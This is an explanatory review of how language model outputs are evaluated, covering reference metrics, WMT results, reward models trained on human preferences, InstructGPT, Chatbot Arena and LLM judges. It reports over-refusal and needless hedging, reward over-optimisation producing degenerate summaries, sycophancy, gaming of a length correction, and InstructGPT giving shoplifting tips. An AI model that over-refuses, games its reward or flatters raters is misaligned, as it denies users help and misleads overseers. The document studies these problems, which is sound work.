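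More references can also cause false matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues describe a translation that contains both "carry" and "take" and gets credit for each because they appear in different references, even though both translate the same source word.

Even a complete set of references would not show which answer a particular user wanted. For letters to landlords, the set would include both friendly requests for a repair and stern letters that prepare a legal claim. A metric that scores an answer against its closest reference would give full marks to either kind, regardless of which one the tenant needed.

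### Comparing meanings instead of words

Embedding metrics address a different fault, the dependence on exact wording. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity and equals 1 when they point the same way.

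The simplest embedding metric in Liu and colleagues' experiment averages the word vectors in each reply, the candidate and the reference, and takes the cosine similarity of the two averages. The weak results in the table above suggest that this is too crude. Liu and colleagues think it mainly measures whether the two replies are on the same topic. In one Twitter exchange, a user wrote of never having felt sadder, another asked why, and a candidate for the next reply said "so happy for you". The embedding metrics rated it highly, probably because it shared common words with the reference and because the vector for "happy" is close to the one for "welcome", which was in the reference.

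BERTScore (2020) improves on averaging in two ways. It takes its vectors from a language model that reads the whole sentence, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and beside "loan". It also compares word with word. Each word in the reference is paired with the most similar word in the candidate, and the average similarity is the recall:

R = (1/|r|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ),

where rᵢ and cⱼ are the vectors of the words in the reference and the candidate, and |r| is the number of words in the reference. Precision P swaps the roles of the two texts, and the final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

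With this method, "They moved the meeting to Friday" can get substantial credit against "The meeting was postponed until Friday", without any list of synonyms. But "Monday" also gets substantial credit against "Friday", because names of weekdays occur in almost identical contexts and so have similar vectors. This error would make people miss the meeting, yet it may lower the score less than it did under METEOR. YiSi-1 (2019), a similar metric, gives more weight to rare words. This helps because some words matter more than others, although rarity is only a rough guide to importance.

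BERTScore's gain over word-overlap metrics such as BLEU also depends on the test. In the 2025 WMT contest, Lavie and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed with human judges slightly more often than BLEU on single translations (0.553 against 0.543). The two metrics agreed with the judges equally well on whole systems.

Better vectors would not solve the film night example. Even an ideal measure of meaning would give the good reply a low score against the reference, because accepting an invitation and refusing it mean different things.

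### Training a metric on human ratings

BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, replace the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from people's scores. BLEURT reads the candidate together with the reference. COMET also reads the source text. In outline, training adjusts the network f to make

Σ (f(source, candidate, reference) − human score)²

as small as possible over a large collection of rated translations. COMET-22, a 2022 version, learned from ratings collected at the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019 and from one further set.

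This improves on counting words or comparing vectors. If raters penalise a wrong date more than an odd preposition, the network can learn to do the same. Because COMET also takes the source text as input, it may give a high score to a good translation that the reference writer didn't think of. COMETKiwi (2022) uses no reference.

However, a trained metric is limited by its training data. COMET-22 was trained on older and mostly shorter texts, and in 2025, on paragraphs in a wider range of languages, it agreed with the human ranking of systems less well than BLEU did (0.709 against 0.770). Part of the reason may be that developers tune translation systems to raise their metric scores. When Lavie and colleagues examined this effect by repeating the comparison on a selected set of systems, COMET-22's agreement rose to 0.770 while BLEU's barely changed.

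Trained metrics may also learn shortcuts. In the 2025 contest, a control metric was given only the translation, like the one that matched a human panel on a 2024 test set. It scored 0.494 on single translations, not very far below COMET-22's 0.539, so some of COMET's success could come from recognising fluent text.

Liu and colleagues had suggested training a metric on ratings of chat replies in 2016, but cautioned that judging whether a reply suits a conversation might be as hard as producing a suitable one. In that case, they wrote, researchers would have to keep using human evaluation alongside rough metrics. The later success of language models as graders makes this look too pessimistic, but they correctly saw that judging a reply requires understanding the conversation. Comparing the reply with a reference is a poor substitute for that.

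Human ratings don't capture what the user wanted either. A COMET score predicts how a bilingual rater would judge a translation. If the client wanted a loose, funny version for an advertisement but the rater was checking for faithfulness, the metric will learn the rater's priorities. Several references, better vectors and trained scores all make the comparison with an approved answer more accurate, but they add no evidence about what this user was trying to do.

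### Translation, where references lasted

These repairs worked best in translation. Trained metrics did well at WMT for several years before 2025, and references remained useful even to the newest graders. In the 2025 results, adding a reference raised the agreement of MetricX-25, a trained metric, with human judges from 0.681 to 0.727 on systems and from 0.524 to 0.539 on single translations. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to grade translations, rose from 0.833 to 0.846 on systems and from 0.499 to 0.549 on single translations. The reference helped TASER more on single translations, which are harder to grade.

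A year later the results had changed. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reprints results from the 2026 contest for eight translation directions, which the table shows beside the 2025 figures from Lavie and colleagues. The last row is the strongest general-purpose language model that graded translations without a reference: GPT-4.1 in 2025 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2026. The two contests used different data and measured agreement on single translations differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

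| Metric | Reference? | Systems, 2025 | Single, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (overlap of letter sequences) | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| General-purpose language model | no | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.924 | 0.736 |

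In 2026 the language model led clearly at both levels, without GPT-4.1's weakness on single translations. But the grader's ability matters a great deal. In *Hy-MT3*'s own figures, a grader built on the older Llama 3.3 averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below chrF's 0.746, although the paper asserts that every grader based on a language model clearly beat the conventional metrics.

These results don't establish that references no longer help. According to the WMT26 task description (2026), that year's references were machine translations that people had corrected, or synthetic texts, whereas earlier contests had mostly used professional translations written from scratch. Corrected machine output tends to stay close to what the system first produced, which could distort any metric that measures similarity to it. The human rating method was also new. We can't tell from these results how much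 of the change comes from better graders and how much from different references.

For *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere had GPT-5.6 Sol grade translations without references instead of using trained metrics. It cited the 2025 contest as evidence that the older methods no longer track human judgement. That was right for ranking translation systems, but on single translations in that contest, MetricX-25 still beat GPT-4.1, by 0.530 to 0.489. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* (2026) that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters outperform traditional neural metrics at ranking systems, also without references.

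References have done worst in literary translation, which gives the translator the most freedom. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review of literary translation by language models. Seven studies in the review reported both overlap scores and the judgements of experts or readers, and the two broadly agreed in only one study.

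## 2019 to 2022: human preference and user intent become the target

A trained metric such as COMET predicts how a person would score an output. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI used similar predictions of human preference to train language models as well as to evaluate them. They trained one model to predict which of several answers people would choose, and then trained a language model to write answers that the first model scored highly.

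Researchers had already trained models on automatic scores, mostly from formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted a method for tasks where no formula closely measures what people want. They started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and paid labellers to pick the best of four outputs. They asked for choices rather than numerical scores because people had struggled to score consistently.

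A model needed only 5,000 human choices to learn to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the retrained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. Summarization was harder. After training on 60,000 labels, the models were "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. The labellers preferred these summaries even to the human-written references.

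Ziegler and colleagues were not very reassured by this. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned what those people reward, which may not be what anyone wanted. The same caution applies to the larger studies that followed.

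### The reference becomes an opponent

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) focused on Reddit posts. Many long Reddit posts end with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a short summary by the poster. The researchers kept 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, and used these summaries as references.

Their procedure had three steps, which they repeated as the models improved:

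1. Show a labeller a post and two summaries, and ask which summary is better. The summaries came from various models and from the posts' authors. The collection grew to 64,832 comparisons.
2. Train a reward model, which gives any summary of a post a single quality score, to predict the labellers' choices.
3. Train the summarising model by reinforcement learning: it writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

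They also supervised their labellers more closely than Ziegler and colleagues had. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, so labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the post. This exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

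The main result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent, which here was the reference. Unlike BLEU or ROUGE, this score gives a model credit for improving on the reference. A win rate of 50% means that the two are equally good, and a higher rate means that the model is better.

A supervised model trained to imitate the references won 43% of its comparisons with them. A model trained on human feedback won 61%, though it had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tenth as many as the supervised model. A feedback model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

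Part of that margin came from length, because the feedback models wrote longer summaries and labellers tended to like the extra coverage. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the two summaries' sources and the log of their length ratio. With the lengths set equal, the larger model's win rate was about 65%. Length also explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

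The comparison with supervised training is harder to interpret. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had quickly written for their own posts, while the feedback models also learned from thousands of hours of work by trained, closely managed labellers. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers write an equally expensive set of good summaries for a supervised model to imitate, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of better human data.

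The references fared worse on news. In the widely used CNN/Daily Mail dataset, labellers gave the reference summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Adjusting for length cut the second figure to 5.68, which is still slightly higher. The researchers examined 20 cases, out of 143, in which labellers had rated the article's opening at least three points above the reference. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that was not in the article. The references were originally "highlights" from news websites, so ROUGE scores on this dataset measured resemblance to texts with a somewhat different purpose.

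### How a reward model learns

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The model turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first summary:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts r to make the following loss as small as possible, where y_w is the summary the labeller chose and y_l the one they rejected:

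loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If the model scores one summary a point above another, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chooses that summary and 1.31 if the labeller chooses the other. Over many similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match how often people choose each summary. Labellers don't have to rate quality with a number, and nobody has to define what a score of 1 means. Leaderboards later used the same formula to fit ratings to public votes.

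The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they used the average score of the reference summaries. Scoring a new summary still requires no reference, because the model reads only the post and the summary.

The reward model detected differences between summaries that word overlap misses. ROUGE-L gives half the maximum score to a summary that reverses who killed whom. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also had labellers improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it.

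The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model also scored a post's title written twice above the same title written once in about 42% of cases.

### Training hard against a score

Agreeing with people on existing summaries is a fairly easy test for a metric. A metric used in training must also stay accurate while the model searches for outputs that score well on it. ROUGE was unreliable even before anyone trained a model to maximize it. It matched the labellers' preference in about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but in about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward model matched their preference in 62% of the pairs from the feedback-trained model. As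 the summaries improved, the remaining differences were ones ROUGE did not measure.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE and reward models as optimisation targets using best-of-N sampling. They generated N summaries of a post with a supervised model, selected the one the metric scored highest, and had people compare it with the reference. A larger N means harder optimisation, and they tested values up to 2,048. The metric's score rises with N by construction, so human judgments were needed to tell whether the selected summaries were better. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller N, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the reward models.

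The reward models had a breaking point too. In reinforcement learning, the researchers guarded against it by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to summary y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability the original supervised model assigns it. The penalty grows when the model in training assigns high probability to text the original would almost never produce. This keeps the trained model's summaries similar to those labellers compared, for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. A smaller β weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from the original.

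Using an earlier version of the reward model, the researchers trained a series of models with different values of β. Light optimisation produced better summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less and less, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

The most heavily optimised model produced very strange summaries. Its summary of a post by a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a plea for help. Its summary of a post about learning gymnastics follows almost the same template. The summaries convey the gist of the posts, but hardly anyone would choose them over the references. The comparisons used to train the reward model presumably included nothing like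 them, so it had not learned to score them low.

Stiennon and colleagues point out that over-optimisation also happens with ROUGE. A learned metric is better than ROUGE over a wider range, but neither can replace human checks of the finished model's outputs.

### InstructGPT

A summary has a fairly fixed purpose, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to almost anything a customer might type, so they needed a general definition of a good answer. They defined it as one that follows the user's intention. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages. They called this objective misaligned because predicting a web page is a different task from helping the person who wrote the prompt.

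"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" divided user intent into explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding biased, toxic or otherwise harmful output.

The criteria came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these words because the words are simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what they wanted. They also called the criteria subtle and ambiguous, and expected helpfulness to the user to conflict with harmlessness to others. Their idea of help went beyond the literal request. For example, if someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, a notation close to raw machine code, the assistant might suggest another approach.

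Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead of honesty. Honesty depends on whether a speaker believes what they say, and the researchers could not tell what a model believed.

Harmlessness fits awkwardly among the user's implicit intentions, because a person who asks how to shoplift without getting caught does not want a refusal. The category mixes what users leave unsaid with what other people are owed, and Ouyang and colleagues had to decide which came first. When collecting training data, they told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluation they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model, InstructGPT, gave tips when asked the question about shoplifting.

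About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, first wrote example answers that GPT-3 was trained to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking produced between 6 pairs (for four outputs) and 36 pairs (for nine). The reward model used the same loss as in the summary experiments, averaged over the pairs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

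The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labellers compared answers from the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters, with answers from four other models of the same size.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% |

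Labellers preferred the outputs of even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on human feedback therefore improved outputs, as labellers judged them, more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

The 85% figure slightly overstates InstructGPT's advantage. GPT-3 tends to continue a text instead of following the instructions in it, so experienced users began their prompts with a few examples of the behaviour they wanted. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such opening, and InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons against GPT-3 with that opening. The test prompts also suited InstructGPT because they came from people using its earlier versions. But the results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

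Models tuned on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public research datasets rewritten as instructions, did worse than a GPT-3 trained to imitate the contractors' answers. Ouyang and colleagues argue that such collections have trouble matching the variety of real requests, and that researchers had designed the datasets around tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Besides affecting scores, the weakness of reference-based metrics had therefore steered researchers away from collecting the tasks that people most wanted done.

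Ouyang and colleagues also evaluated InstructGPT with older metrics such as BLEU. On a French-to-English translation test without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 38.9 BLEU and InstructGPT scored 34.3. They treated the drop as a real loss rather than a flaw in BLEU, and considered it part of an "alignment tax". The score had been as low as 24.2 before they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training.

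### Labellers in place of users

The goal was to serve the user's intention, but contractors rather than customers judged the answers. For each prompt, they guessed what the writer wanted and ranked the outputs accordingly. The score therefore depends on how they guessed, and the paper's appendix reproduces part of their instructions.

Labellers had to work out the task from a prompt that might be a direct instruction, a few examples of a pattern or the start of a text to continue. According to their instructions, a helpful output answers the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", or asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. It does not ramble or assume that "football" means the American game.

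A response also should not invent context. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the reply should not say that the user is busy but free next weekend if the user never said so. Under this rule, a letter to a landlord with an invented date for the heating failure would lose marks. These rules are sensible inferences about what most people want but leave unsaid.

When two outputs were hard to separate, labellers were to imagine asking for help with the task themselves and pick the answer they would prefer to get. This is easier to decide than what the customer wanted, but the labeller's preference may not match the customer's. For example, a labeller who likes thorough answers will prefer one even when the customer needed a single line.

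Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. One example in the appendix is the line "I like to play Call of Duty" written four times. Labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Skipping the least clear of these avoids meaningless judgments, but also removes some of the best tests of whether a model can work out what somebody wants.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If chance would produce 50% agreement, κ is about 0.45, which is modest. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%, so it doesn't undermine the 85% win rate. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This partly addresses Ziegler and colleagues' concern about judging a model with the people who trained it.

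However, adding more labellers would not remove a systematic difference between labellers and customers. The second group of labellers came from the same suppliers and also saw only the prompts, without knowing who had written them or why. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller could misread what a user intended. They did not measure how often this happened, which would have required asking the customers.

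Ouyang and colleagues are open about whose preferences the model follows. The labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled the hard cases. The customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, and some were building products for other people. Such a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which its users may not want. The researchers conclude that their method can align a model with a specific group of people, but they do not claim that this group was the right one.

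InstructGPT's needless hedging probably began with the labelling instructions. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several factors and outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused such hedging by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, a preference that the reward model then learned. Later research on sycophancy examined a more serious version of the problem, in which raters reward answers that please them.

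Evaluation can get closer to user intent by letting the person who wrote the request judge the answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with an assistant and chose between two replies at each step of their own conversations. Those working on helpfulness picked the more helpful and honest reply. These workers knew what they meant, so they did not have to infer a stranger's intention. But a paid worker who asks for a letter to a landlord about broken heating may not have that problem, and they choose between the replies before learning how a landlord would respond.

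## 2023 to 2024: public votes and language models as judges

In April 2023, LMSYS, a research group founded by UC Berkeley and several other universities, opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could submit their own request and choose between two models' answers.

### How the Arena works

A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that name a model or company, so a voter's opinion of a brand should have little effect.

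Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked users to compare answers rather than grade them because a large crowd would not apply one grading scale consistently. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes. The total later passed 3 million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which also criticises developers for testing models privately on the site.

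Arena voters know what they meant by the prompt, unlike InstructGPT's labellers. But like Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, they choose before they have used the answer and have little reason to check facts.

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge two samples of Arena battles without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 90% of the time on one sample and 79% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible, although checking facts can't show which answer better suited what the voter wanted, such as a particular kind of poem.

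The voters' errors made the better model's lead look smaller. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles with the much weaker Llama-2-13B according to voters, and 87% and 89% according to the two students.

The ratings also depend on who visits and what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers. No topic made up more than about 1% of the prompts, but some topics separate models much better than others. In a small test graded by GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B-chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of requests for film recommendations.

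### From votes to ratings

The Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Each language model gets one number ξ for its strength, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

OpenAI's reward models used the same formula to score each answer separately, whereas the Arena gives each model a single score covering all its answers. The Arena fits these scores in the same way, except that it shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of showing that pair.

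The site publishes the results on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. Multiplying ξ by 400 / ln 10, about 174, and adding a constant gives a rating R, for which

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64. A 200-point lead raises this to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. A model can therefore rank first with only a slim advantage. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reprints the May 2024 ratings for hard English prompts, in which GPT-4o had 1293 points and GPT-4-Turbo had 1251. With that 42-point lead, GPT-4o would be expected to win 56% of their battles.

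The formula can also compare models that voters have not compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. The prediction can fail if C is good at exactly the things A is bad at, because one number per model cannot represent that. Like any average, the rating is also a poor guide to the preferences of a voter with unusual needs.

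Ratings are also purely relative. A model can win with a bad answer if the other answer is worse, and only the "both are bad" button records whether either answer was acceptable. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied how people used that button in 1.26 million battles between unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

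Voters' choices between answers stayed much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The rise in "both are bad" votes also appeared when Chen and colleagues followed individual voters, identified by network address, and when they controlled for the language, difficulty and type of prompt. They did not have the text of the prompts, so they could not rule out every change in what people asked for. Still, the most likely explanation is that people got used to better models and expected more.

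Across the whole site, users voted "both are bad" 19.4% of the time in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved so much that a typical one from the later month would have been expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month. A leaderboard that shows only ratings does not reveal that users' rate of outright dissatisfaction barely changed.

### Using GPT-4 as the judge

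Public votes are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every day. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, could predict which ones people would prefer.

They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues graded the answers in three ways:

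- In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly: 6 models make 15 pairs, and 50 models make 1,225.
- In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score from 1 to 10. This is cheaper, but it can miss small differences, and scores may shift when someone replaces the judge with a newer model.
- In reference-guided grading, the judge also sees a solution to the problem.

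The pairwise prompt requires the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. The judge should consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but ignore length. Ignoring length is hard while rewarding detail, because more detailed answers are usually longer.

To check the verdicts, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that LLM judges are as good as people rests on these figures, which leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those cases included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Guessing would give 50% agreement without those cases and 33% with them, so including them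 lowers GPT-4's agreement corrected for chance (κ) from about 0.70 to 0.49.

The figures also depend on which models the judge compares. Agreement was about 70% when two models were evenly matched and close to 100% when one was far better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so many comparisons were easy. A developer choosing between two good versions of one model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

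GPT-4 agreed with Arena votes about as often, 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. This is the more relevant test for user intent because the voters had written the prompts.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them its reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The reasoning may have included points they had missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

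### Giving the judge a reference

GPT-4 could misjudge answers to math problems that it was able to solve itself. One problem was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got the right answer, $280, when it solved the problem by itself. When judging two models' answers, $115 and $295, it wrote out the correct sum for each kind of book but added them up to $295 and marked the second answer correct.

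In a test on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, although it often copied a mistake from the answers it was grading. Having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate conversation, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3.

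Twenty cases are very few, but the idea makes sense. The judge uses the reference as an answer key, so an answer can use completely different words and still be right. The key only helps if it is correct, however, and a judge that writes its own key will mark a correct answer wrong whenever it gets the problem wrong.

*G-Eval* (Liu, 2023) used GPT-4 to score texts that have no right answer, without comparing them to a reference. GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then filled in a form with scores. Its scores for summaries had a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, which is only moderate but well above all earlier methods. Such judges may also favour text written by language models, according to the paper.

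### Order and length

Zheng and colleagues tested language model judges for two simple biases. To test for order bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so the two answers were of similar quality, and showed them to the judge in both orders. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list. A good judge should not prefer the padded version.

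| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Chose whichever answer came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

The order test was deliberately hard, because the two answers were so similar that even a person might struggle to choose between them. A fair judge could have called a tie, but these judges often picked the first answer.

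The usual correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments, and although a tie is an improvement on a biased verdict, it doesn't help decide which answer was better. To compare models rather than single answers, evaluators can instead judge each pair once, in random order, and rely on the errors to cancel over many questions.

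Length is harder to correct because a longer answer may be better. Its effect on scores can also be large. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, sends 805 requests to a model and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own ordinary answers. Its win rate rose from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

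Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression for the log-odds that model m beats baseline b on request x:

log-odds = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x.

The first term is the difference in general strength. The middle term is the effect of length, and the tanh function makes it level off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from more length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the request. To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all requests. Stiennon and colleagues had used a similar regression on human choices between summaries.

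With the correction, the win rate was 41.9% for the concise version and 51.6% for the detailed one. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, because the concise answers could have left out something useful. The correction also changed the ranking of different models. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. It overtook a model from Snorkel that wrote answers almost twice as long and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

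The corrected ranking matched the Arena's more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 over 38 models. The improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). If it is real, it suggests GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than the Arena's voters did.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the losses to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

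### Style in the public votes

Presentation sways people too. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that came close to the top of the Arena. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, reviewed its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o-mini used a lot of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The refusals are a good reason to prefer GPT-4o-mini, since a refusal gives the user nothing.

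LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate style from content by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature the regression uses the relative difference

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B),

rescaled so that the four can be compared. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra words matter a lot when the other answer has 20 words and very little when it has 500.

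Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of the rescaled feature is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer wins about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. That equals about 43 Elo points, the same as GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so a good part of the apparent appeal of lists comes from the length of the answers that contain them.

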